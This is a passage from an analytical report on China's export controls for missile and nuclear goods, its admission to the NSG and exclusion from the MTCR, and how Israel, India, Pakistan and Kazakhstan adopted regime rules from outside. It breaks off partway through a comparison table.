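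In April 2012 North Korea paraded what appeared to be a new long-range missile on a 16-wheeled Chinese vehicle. A subsidiary of a state aerospace group had made the vehicles, and another company, Wuhan Sanjiang, had shipped them from Shanghai the previous August, describing them in its documents as off-road trucks. An American official called this "poor performance" in applying UN sanctions rather than deliberate proliferation, since a North Korean front company might have bought the bare chassis for civilian use. The United States imposed no sanctions, so the count leaves out this transfer, although it was one of the best documented of the decade.

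### Missile transfers up to 2026

The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to the US government, the Chinese state is no longer directly involved in transfers of complete missile systems. This is a large change from when it sold M-11s to Pakistan. Lincy (2021) describes a possible exception in *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"*, testimony to a commission set up by Congress. Saudi Arabia reportedly received Chinese DF-21 medium-range ballistic missiles in 2007. China has not confirmed the sale, which could not have happened without the state. State companies have also exported armed drones, some at or near the MTCR's Category I threshold.

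Companies and individuals kept selling parts and materials. In 2007 Singapore, working with US intelligence, intercepted a container of chemicals for solid missile fuel on its way from China to an Iranian missile organisation. In September 2024 the US State Department sanctioned a Chinese supplier of equipment that Pakistan could use to test large rocket motors. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned five companies based in China for their part in a network buying propellant ingredients for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

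Lincy finds that private traders dealing in dual-use goods have replaced state companies as the main concern, though the change is not complete. Wuhan Sanjiang, the state-owned exporter of the North Korean trucks, sent defence-related items to a Pakistani missile developer in 2014. The United States sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang in 2017 for selling navigation equipment and sensors worth more than $1 million to an Iranian military electronics company, and again in 2020 for supporting Iran's missile programme.

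The State Department's annual reports on compliance with arms control commitments used to cover these sales. The 2019 edition said that in 2018 Chinese suppliers had continued to send items on the MTCR's list to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. The 2023 edition said that the United States had raised a number of cases with China in 2022 and that most remained unresolved. The 2024 and 2025 editions do not cover Chinese missile transfers.

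That silence is not evidence of improvement. In another series of reports, the State Department said that Chinese firms and individuals had tried to supply missile programmes in both 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 it described companies and people in China as Iran's primary source of a range of goods for its ballistic missiles. A State Department official had used almost the same words in 2014, calling China's economy the "primary source of supply" for programmes in Iran and North Korea.

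### How China answers

China's most consistent reply is that it enforces its own laws and UN Security Council sanctions, and has no duty to enforce American ones. In October 2010, the State Department said that China had promised to investigate information from the United States about Chinese companies dealing with Iran. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that China was following "the letter" of the UN resolutions. When the United States cut the Bank of Kunlun off from its financial system in 2012 for handling Iranian payments, China demanded that it reverse the decision.

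This is a serious objection for oil, gasoline and ordinary banking. The Security Council had not banned Iran's energy trade, and China had never agreed to ban it. But China's 2002 regulations required a licence to export missile parts, and in December 2006 China voted for a Security Council resolution that obliged every state to prevent transfers that could help Iran develop nuclear delivery systems. A Chinese prosecutor could therefore have charged Lee under Chinese law, without relying on American law.

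China has other reasons to resist American requests. It resented the 1993 inspection of a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, that the United States suspected of carrying chemicals to Iran. It had further reason to doubt American intelligence when no weapons of mass destruction were found in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. In 2002 a foreign ministry official argued that the United States could not complain about Chinese exports while selling arms to Taiwan, which he called "also a kind of proliferation".

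*Bridging the gap* (Huang 2012), a study published by the UK government, reports that Chinese officials and experts acknowledged in private that China had a problem with enforcement at home. It adds that enforcement usually lags behind declared policy in other countries too, and that China had simply started later than the regimes' established members.

### Too weak, complicit or unwilling

The small licensing office, the missing database and the lack of customs codes suggest that China could not enforce its rules. The tributyl phosphate case suggests the same, because officials acted once they knew what to look for. China also exports so many industrial goods that it would probably be a leading source for Iran's buyers even with average enforcement. Buyers route foreign goods through China as well. In 2009, a Shanghai company ordered 108 Swiss-made pressure gauges through an agent in Taiwan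 for transfer to Iran, where they could have been used in uranium centrifuges.

But a lack of capacity doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because China did not always act when another government gave it a name. William Burns, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2010 that China had followed up American information "in some cases" and that the record was mixed. Lee's name had been public for years. Most of the cases that the United States raised in 2022 were still open a year later. A shortage of trained staff explains weak enforcement in 2004 well, but it is a poor explanation for 2022, two decades after China published its missile list.

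Some American officials suspected that the Chinese government had approved more of the trade than it admitted. In March 2002 George Tenet, the CIA director, told the Senate that Chinese companies sometimes acted on their own, but that at other times the government condoned what they did. Two years later Lowell Jacoby, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Chinese companies were still involved in Pakistani and Iranian weapons programmes, "in some cases" without the government's knowledge, and Kan infers from this that the government knew in other cases.

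These statements deserve some weight, but neither identified a particular shipment the leadership had approved. State ownership doesn't prove that the leadership approved a sale, because a company with a ministry's rank may be able to ignore the licensing office. If the sale of DF-21s to Saudi Arabia took place, the leadership must have approved it. For a private trader like Lee, secret approval is possible but isn't needed to explain what happened, since he could carry on as long as nobody stopped him. Lincy describes the state as tolerating this private trade, "if not openly" encouraging it.

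Vann Van Diepen, who had by then left the State Department, told *Politico* in 2017 that even if the Chinese state did not direct the transfers, it had not devoted "the priority, effort, or resources" to stopping them. When that goes on for 20 years, he said, "over time it becomes a choice". On this view, the weak capacity that Medeiros found in 2004 is partly evidence of a lack of will, because a government decides how many licensing officers to hire. Medeiros also wrote that the lack of money and trained staff suggested a lack of political will, though he could not say how much of the weak enforcement came from limited capacity and how much from limited will.

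Weak enforcement may at first have reflected a ministry's neglect rather than a decision by the leadership. But the United States had raised these transfers with China for years, including in diplomatic cables between 2003 and 2009, so the leadership had many chances to find out. China also acted when it saw a strong enough reason. It stopped the chemical shipment to North Korea, and in late 2010, under American pressure, it reportedly told its oil companies informally to slow their work in Iran.

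Van Diepen's explanation therefore fits Lee's case better than weak capacity or secret approval does. It also implies that the United States was partly responsible, because it did not always treat the matter as urgent. When Bush met President Hu Jintao on 1 June 2003, nine days after sanctioning NORINCO over missile technology for Iran, they did not discuss the sanctions. The day after the State Department offered its reward for Lee, its spokesperson said that the United States and China were working closely together on non-proliferation. China could reasonably have concluded that leaving such traders alone would have few consequences for it.

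## China's applications to join in 2004 and the lists since then

In 2004 China applied to join two of the regimes whose lists it had copied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) admitted it that May. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) could not agree on China's application in October, and it is still not a member. China had already published a list close to the regime's own in both cases, so the lists do little to explain the different results.

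### Admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The United States first suggested NSG membership to China in 1995, but China chose the less demanding Zangger Committee. By the autumn of 2003, Chinese officials in Vienna were asking how the NSG treated contracts a country had signed before joining. John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, called this "a sure sign of serious intent" in testimony that the House Committee on International Relations published as *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004).

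China applied on 26 January 2004. It promised to follow the group's guidelines and lists once admitted, and to require by law that buyers accept full-scope safeguards (inspections at all their nuclear facilities). In March the group's chairman concluded that China had taken all the necessary steps. By mid-May nine members had replied in favour, including the United States, Russia and South Korea. Another 21, all in the European Union, wanted to discuss the application at the annual plenary because Russia was hesitating over Estonia and Lithuania, which had also applied, and they wanted all the applicants considered together. The group admitted China, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta at the end of May.

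The doubts about China came mostly from Washington. Zaborsky writes in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, and Defense Department officials privately opposed admitting China. At the House hearing on 18 May, the committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, called China "one of the principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology.

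Wolf could point to China's dual-use list, which closely copied the NSG's. In 1997 an American negotiator had offered China the NSG list, already translated into Chinese. The Chinese side answered that it could not slavishly copy what others had done, but then published a list that matched "right down to the indentations". Wolf relied more on China's conduct. China had largely ended its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it had not obstructed the Zangger Committee in seven years of membership. He conceded that its record on missiles and chemicals was worse, but argued that making NSG membership depend on those exports would end China's cooperation on nuclear exports without improving its record on the others.

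### Refusal by the missile regime

China's foreign minister wrote to the MTCR's chairman in September 2003 that China was ready to consider membership. Officials from the two sides compared China's missile list with the regime's Annex in Paris in early 2004 and discussed enforcement in Beijing that June. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* dates China's application to join to July 2004.

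The members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October and did not reach the consensus needed to admit China. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* quotes an American official as saying, "They're not there yet." In the weeks before the meeting, the United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of them, Xinshidai, specifically over missiles. At the next plenary, in Madrid in September 2005, the members decided not to discuss China's membership. Russia and the United Kingdom gave China more credit for its progress than the United States did, but agreed that it still had to stop more of its sensitive exports. Huang later named the United States as the main country blocking China's entry.

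Ten other applicants, including Romania, Kazakhstan and Slovenia, failed to get in at Seoul along with China. Romania did not export missile technology, so a lack of consensus could keep out a country that posed little risk.

The stated reason for treating China differently in the two regimes was enforcement, and it is credible. Wolf told Congress that China's 2002 rules matched the MTCR on paper, but that Chinese companies did not yet believe they had to obey the rules. The great majority of American sanctions cases concerned missiles and chemicals. Beijing could also control nuclear exports more easily, because only a few designated companies could make them, whereas many private firms could sell missile parts.

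The United States may have had another reason to be stricter about the MTCR, since membership would have shielded most licensed Chinese exports from American missile sanctions, though no official appears to have said so in 2004.

Chinese officials told Huang that they found the refusal ironic, since China had applied as a gesture of goodwill and got nothing back. They also saw little point in applying to the Wassenaar Arrangement before the MTCR had let China in. A 2021 Chinese government white paper, published in China Daily's *China's Export Controls*, is milder. It records the 2004 application and five rounds of dialogue with the MTCR, and says that China has kept up contact since.

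China has been more critical in the UN General Assembly. According to SIPRI, China sponsored resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that described export controls as placing "undue restrictions" on developing countries' access to technology. In 2022 its diplomats did not rule out setting up alternatives to the regimes, though the 2024 resolution was more moderate.

### The Chashma reactors

China's reactor sales to Pakistan are the best test of whether joining the NSG changed what China exported. China had built a power reactor at Chashma, which began operating in 2000. It signed a contract for a second in early May 2004, about three weeks before the NSG admitted it. Pakistan did not accept full-scope safeguards, so the group's guidelines would have barred a member from making a new sale. But a grandfather clause let new members complete contracts they had signed before joining.

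At the House hearing, Gary Ackerman, a Democrat from New York, asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and was not aware that anyone in the US government had asked for it, though the administration had requested "full information" about the project. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted China to put the exact scope of its commitments to Pakistan in writing before the group admitted China. He warned that China might otherwise justify more reactors later as follow-on contracts.

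When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it told the other members that an older framework agreement with Pakistan committed it to supplying a second power reactor, more research reactors, and fuel for all of them, according to *Pakistan Deal Signals China's Growing Nuclear Assertiveness* (Hibbs 2010). *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports that people present at the time recalled China also saying it did not intend to sell Pakistan any further power reactors. In October 2008, China agreed to build two more in Pakistan.

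China's justification changed within a few months. In the spring of 2010 Chinese officials defended the sale on political grounds. They argued that Pakistan's position had to be considered too, since the United States had persuaded the NSG in 2008 to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards rule. Diplomats from other NSG countries expected China not to invoke the old agreement, because China had not claimed in 2004 that it covered later power reactors. At the plenary that June, China said only that its exports would follow the guidelines. In September, Kan reports, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the third and fourth reactors were "based on" a Chinese-Pakistani agreement of 2003.

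That defence is weak if the accounts of 2004 are accurate, because in that year China listed what the agreement covered. Accepting it would also leave the safeguards rule with little force. A contract for one reactor ends when the supplier has delivered it, but if a general agreement to cooperate is enough for an exemption, China can keep adding reactors for as long as the agreement lasts.

The United States rejected the defence. Robert Blake, an assistant secretary of state, said in 2010 that China would need an exemption from the NSG, and the administration decided to vote against one. In March 2011 he called the new reactors "inconsistent" with the commitments China had made on joining (quoted in Horner, *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead*). China does not appear to have asked for an exemption, and the United States could not stop the sale because the NSG's guidelines are not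 binding. Also in March 2011, the United States supported an agreement to place the two reactors under IAEA inspection, because it considered inspected reactors better than uninspected ones.

Both reactors were supplying electricity by mid-2017, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*. China and Pakistan signed an agreement that year for a fifth reactor at Chashma. Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved* puts its price at about $4.8 billion, mostly financed by Chinese credit. The IAEA's board unanimously approved inspections for it in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States still considers only the first two reactors at Chashma consistent with China's NSG commitments.

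### Did membership change China's conduct?

Membership seems to have delayed the reactors without preventing them. Pakistan pressed for the third and fourth in 2006, but China held back. Pakistani diplomats said China was waiting to see whether the American deal with India would go through. China went ahead after the NSG made its exception for India. A non-member would have had less reason to wait, although China may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

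India's exemption gave China a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment. But the United States had asked the other members for the exemption and China had agreed to it, whereas China gave the other members few details of its own sale. Hibbs (2013) thought that China and Pakistan might have been pressing the group to grant Pakistan similar access. Western diplomats had told him three years earlier that China would not push hard for this, because Pakistan was a small market and a general exemption would not bring Chinese companies much more business.

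The reactors are under IAEA inspection, so they are not evidence that China resumed its help for Pakistan's bomb. The American objection concerns Pakistan's other facilities, which are not inspected. According to the Congressional Research Service, US government reports say that the Chinese state has stopped taking a direct part in nuclear proliferation. But most of that change came before 2004. China had sharply reduced its sensitive nuclear exports in the 1990s, and this was one of Wolf's main arguments for letting it in. Its improved conduct therefore helped it gain membership, but it is less clear that membership led to further improvement.

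NSG membership had a clearer effect on China's rules. China wrote the full-scope safeguards requirement into its regulations, as promised, and according to its 2021 white paper, it routinely updates its nuclear lists in line with the NSG's.

### A missile list dated August 2002

China's missile list went much longer without an update. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024), published just before China replaced its separate lists in late 2024, gives the publication dates of the versions then in force.

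| Chinese list | Regime it follows | Is China a member? | Version in force until late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear dual-use goods | NSG | Since 2004 | December 2017 |
| Biological goods | Australia Group | No | July 2006 |
| Chemicals and equipment | Australia Group | No | October 2002 |
| Missile goods | MTCR | No | August 2002 |

The MTCR changed its Annex repeatedly during those 22 years. At the Seoul meeting, where they put off China's application, the members added precision ball bearings, which are critical parts for liquid-fuel rocket engines. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) marks a further change, adopted that March, to an entry on materials. China could have amended its missile list after each change, but the list still carried its original date. Huang wrote in 2012 that China's lists had broadened since 2004 to reflect most of the regimes' standards.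 That fits the nuclear and biological lists, which China reissued, better than the missile list.

There seems to be no published item-by-item comparison of China's missile list with the Annex for 2024, so it is uncertain how much they differed by then. China's list had left out some Annex items from the start, and each later addition to the Annex could widen the gap. The catch-all clause and temporary controls could cover some of the missing items, so the gap mattered most for exports where nobody had warned the authorities about the buyer.

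Exclusion from the MTCR probably contributed to the drift. A member has to answer to the others if it neglects an agreed change, whereas China, once the membership talks stalled, had little reason to seek the high-level approval that each amendment to its missile list needed. But exclusion can't be the whole explanation. The Annex is public, and China updated its biological list in 2006 while outside the Australia Group, although the regular consultations it began with that group the same year may have helped.

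The way officials applied the list was a more serious problem than its date. The Arms Control Association's 2005 survey overstated the match when it called the Chinese list "virtually identical" to the Annex, but it found that officials took a very narrow view of which goods had a military use when they judged applications to export dual-use goods to countries such as Iran. Updating the list would not have corrected how they made those judgments.

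### One list for everything

China has since replaced the separate lists with a single system. The Export Control Law of 2020 put dual-use goods, arms and nuclear exports under one statute. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which covers dual-use items, took effect on 1 December 2024 together with a unified control list. The list merges more than ten earlier ones and gives every item a five-character code similar to those on the American list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Releases Consolidated Dual-use Items Control List*.

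The unified list keeps the copied entries. ChemRadar's *China Unveils List of Dual-Use Items Subject to Export Control* reports that it took over the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile lists and rearranged them into ten industrial sectors. SIPRI finds that the recent reforms have made China's lists more detailed and brought them closer to the regimes' lists, including Wassenaar's dual-use list, which China had declined to copy in 2002. The reforms may have undone some of the drift in the missile entries, though SIPRI doesn't say which entries changed.

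Other entries serve China's own aims. Since 2023, China has added rare earths and other critical minerals, along with the technology for producing them. Some of these materials are also on the regimes' lists, but only in particular forms, such as those above a certain purity. China controls them in other forms too, as well as materials that other governments don't generally regard as dual-use. The 2020 law allows this because it covers goods related to China's "national security and interest" as well as its non-proliferation duties.

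China's yearly catalogue of goods that need a licence is still growing. It went from about 762 items in 2025 to about 846 in 2026, an 11 percent increase, according to China Briefing's *Dual Use Item and Technology Catalogue 2025vs2026 Comparison* (2026).

China also uses its export controls to retaliate. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in January 2026 it banned all dual-use exports to military users in Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. It now claims authority over foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods, though it had criticised the United States for doing the same.

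China built its licensing system partly by copying the regimes, and the system has since become useful to it for other purposes. The government therefore has a stronger interest in competent licensing than it had in 2004, when controls mainly restrained Chinese exporters for the benefit of other countries. But it may still police exports of missile parts to Iran less closely than exports of rare earths to American arms makers.

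### A wasted opening or a reward rightly withheld

Zaborsky argued just before the Seoul meeting that the MTCR should admit China. The regime had already relaxed its standards to let in countries that exported no missile technology, and he thought it made far more sense to admit a major exporter. Membership would support the officials in Beijing who had improved the rules and would make backsliding harder. He added that sanctions had achieved little because most of the sanctioned companies did no business with Americans. China would have something to lose if membership led to joint space projects and renewed satellite launches.

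Some later events support Zaborsky. The missile list did not change, China lost interest in Wassenaar, and the MTCR's members gave up the chance to send China their notices of refused sales and hold it to the rule against undercutting those refusals. But Zaborsky also expected China to read the MTCR's rules as narrowly as possible and look for loopholes if lucrative sales were at stake. The later reactors at Chashma suggest he was right to expect this. As a member, China could also have blocked changes to the Annex.

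The case for refusal is that admitting China would have rewarded it for rules it was not enforcing. The Arms Control Association's survey noted that Chinese missile-related transfers to Iran continued while the application was pending, when China had most reason to prevent them. It described China's approach as bargaining, with narrow and legalistic compliance. Even NORINCO's compliance programme began as an offer in exchange for the lifting of American sanctions, and the United States rejected the offer. Chinese sales to Iran and Pakistan over the next two decades also give little reason to think China was about to enforce its rules in 2004.

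On balance the refusal looks justified. Membership would probably have kept the list current, but it is hard to see how it would have stopped private traders whom the Chinese authorities could already prosecute. The members handled the refusal less well. Withholding membership could influence China only if its government knew how to earn it. The nuclear bargain of 1997 had rested on steps that were easy to check, but for the MTCR China had to show better enforcement, and the members never said publicly how much improvement would be enough. Huang recommended in 2012 that they acknowledge China's improvements, keep talking and help train its officials, but by then the dialogue on membership had stalled.

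## Other states that followed the lists from outside: Israel, India, Pakistan and Kazakhstan

Israel, India, Pakistan and Kazakhstan also adopted regime rules from outside, with very different results. The United States gave Israel the protection from missile sanctions that China never obtained. India gained access to nuclear trade and then joined three of the four regimes. Pakistan copied much the same lists at almost the same time but got neither benefit. Kazakhstan gave up little by using the formal adherence procedure of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and it gained little.

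### Israel

In autumn 1991 Israel's position resembled China's. American intelligence had found that Israel had exported ballistic missile components to South Africa, and a law passed the year before required President George H. W. Bush to impose sanctions or waive them. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga 1994) records that Israeli and Pentagon officials discussed the regime in September and that, according to Israeli sources, the United States threatened sanctions if Israel did not comply. On 3 October Israel announced that it would abide by the regime's restrictions by the end of the year, and Bush waived the sanctions. A pro-Israel lobbyist quoted in JTA's *Sanctions Waived Against Israel After It Sold Arms to Pretoria* said the pledge "wipes away any past transgressions". China made its first pledge the following month and received a waiver in March 1992.

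Israel had reportedly hoped to wait until the end of 1992, when it would have completed missile-related contracts with South Africa and China. Officials told *The Washington Post*, in a report summarised by the Institute for Palestine Studies, that Bush did not want to weaken Israel by punishing it publicly just before a peace conference.

Israel's and China's pledges had different legal effects. The United States recognised Israel as an adherent from January 1992, and Ozga notes that it granted this status only to countries with which it had reached a bilateral accord. According to Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, Israel's pledge exempts it from potential sanctions under the American arms export law. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* describes both Israel and China as self-declared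 adherents, but China never secured this exemption.

Israel accepted more export rules in 2005, again under American pressure. It had planned to sell China spare parts for Harpy attack drones, which American officials feared could help China strike command centres in Taiwan. In response, the United States suspended work with Israel on several military projects, including a new combat aircraft. In August the two defence ministries signed a classified memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*, Israel would follow parts of the Wassenaar Arrangement without joining it, starting with controls on dual-use sensors and lasers. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Israel also agreed to reorganise the defence ministry's export controls. The United States did not get a veto over Israeli sales, but it would restore cooperation only in stages, as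 Israel carried out the agreement.

Israel's 2007 defence export control law gave its commitments a basis in legislation. Israel has since applied the same approach to newer goods. WorldECR's *States must sign new Israeli spyware end-user declaration* reports that the Israeli government describes its controls on cyber exports as based on the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The evidence on Israel's missile exports is favourable but limited. Carlos Sersale di Cerisano, an Argentine diplomat who led a visit to Israel while he chaired the MTCR, told JTA that the country was "implementing all MTCR guidelines". A form from the Israeli Defense Export Control Agency (2024) requires buyers to promise not to modify or copy the goods without the agency's consent. China's 2002 missile regulations omitted this assurance, which the MTCR's Guidelines call for. However, the form shows only what Israel asks of buyers,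 and a visiting chairman sees mostly what the host government shows him.

American sanctions provide the longest record of Chinese transfers, but they are a poor measure of Israeli ones. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001) names China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia as countries whose companies or agencies had been subject to missile sanctions. It does not name Israel, but American law generally exempts from these sanctions sales that a recognised adherent has licensed. An Israeli sale and an identical Chinese sale could therefore have had different consequences.

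Israel is also a major exporter. *The MTCR at 30* (van Ham, 2017) puts its share of global drone exports at more than half. Since Israel has no vote in the regime, it presses its interests through Washington. In July 2020 the Trump administration relaxed its policy on exporting slower drones, and Israel later tried to persuade the United States not to restore the restrictions, according to Shephard's *Déjà vu hovers over MTCR but manufacturer fears may prove unfounded*.

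### India

India was at first one of the MTCR's sharpest critics, objecting that it discriminated against developing countries and held back their economies. In February 1991 A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who ran India's missile programme and later became its president, said that one of the programme's aims was to combat the regime. Until March 2000, the United States had a policy of refusing licences for exports to listed Indian nuclear and missile organisations, even for goods that were on no control list.

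The two countries changed course in July 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a nuclear agreement. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme, open the civilian ones to international inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It also agreed to align its export controls with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the MTCR. In return, Bush promised to seek changes to American law and the NSG's rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel.

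India already had a national control list and had passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction a few weeks before the announcement. The agreement committed India to matching the regimes' lists and applying their guidelines. At their plenary that September, the MTCR's members welcomed India's plan to adhere unilaterally, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

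India received its main reward in September 2008, when the NSG exempted it from the rule that buyers must accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities. In granting the exemption, the NSG cited India's promises, including those on export controls. India has since imported uranium from countries including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, while keeping its nuclear weapons and staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

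Joining the regimes took India longer. Barack Obama announced US support for India's entry to the MTCR in November 2010, but Italy blocked the application in October 2015. India was then prosecuting two Italian marines over the deaths of two fishermen, and most observers connected the veto with that dispute. India joined in June 2016, after what NTI calls a "deal" with Italy. It entered the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. Later that year the United States let American companies ship India many sensitive goods without individual licences, citing India's membership of three regimes as a reason.

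India also joined the MTCR on generous terms. Spector notes that the United States had supported several earlier applicants only on the condition that they give up Category I missiles. India kept its missiles, as the established nuclear powers in the regime had.

India has exported few missiles, so there is little evidence by which to judge its conduct. Its best-known sale is of BrahMos cruise missiles to the Philippines, which received the first in 2024. The export version's advertised range is 290 km, just below the regime's threshold, much as the M-11's was. But it carries a much lighter warhead than the M-11, so the sale does not raise the same question about whether reducing the payload would extend the range.

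### Adherence as a route to membership

Several other states had taken the same path as India, but more quickly. The pledges below range from a state's own declaration to an agreement with the United States.

| State | Pledged or began to follow MTCR rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | March 1991 | Joined in September 1991 |
| Argentina | May 1991 | Joined in late 1993 |
| South Africa | November 1992 | Joined in September 1995 |
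| Russia | November 1993 | Joined in 1995 |
| India | 2005 | Joined in June 2016 |
| Israel | October 1991 | Applied, still outside |
| Romania | By 2001 | Applied in 1992, still outside |
| Kazakhstan | October 2017, under the formal procedure | Applied by 2004, still outside |

Some of these states had to do more than follow the export rules. Argentina cancelled its Condor II missile when it made its pledge. According to an NTI chronology, South Africa had already declared itself an adherent when it signed an agreement with the United States in October 1994 to end its missile development programme. A month later the State Department set aside $500,000 to help destroy a South African rocket motor test facility. The members admitted South Africa the following year.

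Adherence worked best as a route to membership while the regime was expanding. SIPRI (2023) finds that growth largely stopped in the early 2000s and that the members are deadlocked over new applicants. India is the only state they have admitted since 2004. Romania, a NATO ally of the United States, has waited since 1992, so adherence and good relations with Washington did not guarantee membership. A single government can also block an applicant for unrelated reasons, as Italy did with India.

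### Why India is still outside the NSG

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, with American support. When the group met in Seoul that June, China led the opposition on the grounds that India had not signed the NPT, and several other members wanted to agree first on criteria for applicants outside the treaty. Membership of the NPT or an equivalent regional treaty is one of the factors the group considers. India cannot easily meet this condition, because the NPT recognises only countries that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India would have to give up its weapons to join the treaty.

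China's objection to admitting India has some basis in principle. Members founded the NSG in response to India's first nuclear test, and admitting India would give a state outside the NPT a vote on rules meant to support the treaty. But China has sold reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT. Pakistan applied to the NSG days after India did, and China has argued for a common rule covering both countries. China also has an obvious interest in denying its main Asian rival a diplomatic success. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons matters most.

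India has joined the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, the three regimes that China does not belong to. The NSG admitted China in 2004, so China can veto India's entry there, even though India has copied the regimes' lists. The MTCR's members kept China out of their regime, though it too had copied the lists.

Exclusion from the NSG does India less harm because the 2008 exemption lets it buy reactors and fuel. But India cannot vote on changes to the group's rules. In June 2011 the NSG tightened its conditions for transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology and made NPT membership one of them. India protested that this weakened the exemption it had won three years earlier, but as a non-member it could not block the change.

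### Pakistan

Pakistan wrote its export control law after the worst known failure of nuclear export controls. A. Q. Khan, the head of its enrichment programme, had run a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network collapsed after centrifuge parts bound for Libya were seized in October 2003. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Pakistan never tried him or let foreign investigators question him.

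In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. Van Ham notes that the resolution sets no minimum standard for these laws, so each state can decide how to comply. Pakistan's approach was fairly demanding. In September 2004 its parliament passed an export control act with a catch-all clause and prison terms of up to 14 years. In October 2005 the government published control lists modelled on those of the NSG, the MTCR and the Australia Group. It later created a licensing division within the foreign ministry.

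On paper, Pakistan's system was better organized than China's, because Pakistan had one statute for nuclear, biological and missile-related goods 16 years before China passed its own unified law. Pakistan also used the regimes' technical work without belonging to any of them, as China had in the 1990s.

Pakistan received no reward comparable to India's. The United States made it a major non-NATO ally in June 2004, but mainly for its help in Afghanistan and against al-Qaeda. When Pakistan asked for a nuclear agreement like India's, Bush refused during a visit to Islamabad in March 2006, saying the two countries had different needs and histories. According to NTI, an MTCR delegation discussed export controls with Pakistani officials in January 2017, and another heard about new Pakistani legislation in March 2018. Pakistan still belongs to none of the four regimes, though the Arms Control Association's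 *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests it as a possible future member of the MTCR.

Pakistan may have been trying mainly to avoid punishment. It had just admitted that its most famous scientist sold centrifuges abroad, and it needed to show that this would not happen again, so it had a strong reason to pass a law quickly whatever the United States offered. It also wanted recognition as a responsible nuclear power on equal terms with India, which would explain why it kept the lists and applied to the NSG after Bush had turned it down.

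No network on the scale of Khan's has come to light in Pakistan since 2004. That is encouraging, but the new law is only one possible reason. Khan's exposure removed the central figure, and foreign intelligence agencies have watched Pakistan closely since. Pakistan also mainly buys missile technology, as its long dependence on Chinese suppliers shows, and a country with few controlled goods to sell gives up little by restricting their export.

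### Kazakhstan and the formal procedure

Kazakhstan wanted to join the MTCR long before it became an adherent. The members put off its application in 2004, along with China's, and in April 2009 Kazakhstan's foreign ministry named membership a foreign policy priority. The country hosts the Baikonur cosmodrome, where Russia launches many of its spacecraft. In March 2017 an MTCR delegation visited to discuss Kazakhstan's export controls and space activities. That October Kazakhstan became the third state to use the formal adherence procedure.

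Estonia and Latvia were the first to declare adherence to the MTCR, which welcomed their declarations of the previous year in its October 2015 statement. Cyprus became an adherent later. The MTCR's anniversary message of October 2022 named only Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia, but Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that SIPRI counted four adherents by the autumn of 2024.

Becoming a formal adherent to the MTCR changed very little for Estonia, Latvia and Cyprus. The European Union's dual-use regulation already required them, as member states, to control the goods on the MTCR's list. Cyprus had applied for full membership of the regime in July 2003, according to CyprusNet's *Cyprus Disarmament and Terrorism*, and had adopted its rules well before becoming a formal adherent. While they were blocked from membership, these governments seem to have used the adherence procedure to get recognition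 for what they were already doing.

Kazakhstan is the more informative case because no European regulation applied to it. By writing to the MTCR, it committed itself to the whole list and to future changes it could not vote on. There is little public evidence on whether this changed its licensing decisions. Since 2022 Western governments have pressed Kazakhstan to stop traders from re-exporting electronics and other goods to Russia, with which it shares a customs union, but that pressure mostly concerns sanctions on Russia, which the MTCR does not administer.

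The rewards for adhering were small. An adherent appears on the regime's website and can expect closer contact with its members, but a letter to the regime does not by itself protect the state from American sanctions. SIPRI recommended that members expand the benefits and engage with adherents more consistently. Only four states adhered in more than a decade, and three of them had to follow the list anyway.

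Many other states apply the list without using the procedure, and many more do not apply it at all. Export Compliance Daily describes a SIPRI study of private space companies that covered 49 states outside the regime, including the four adherents. More than half of the 49 had companies working on missile-related technology. Just over a third of those states had included the current or an earlier version of the regime's list in their national controls.

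### What could explain the different outcomes

China resembles each of these states in some respects, but none of them in all.

| State | Relations with Washington when it adopted the rules | Size as a missile or drone supplier | Main reward | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Close partner | Large | Sanctions waiver, then a lasting exemption | Outside all four regimes |
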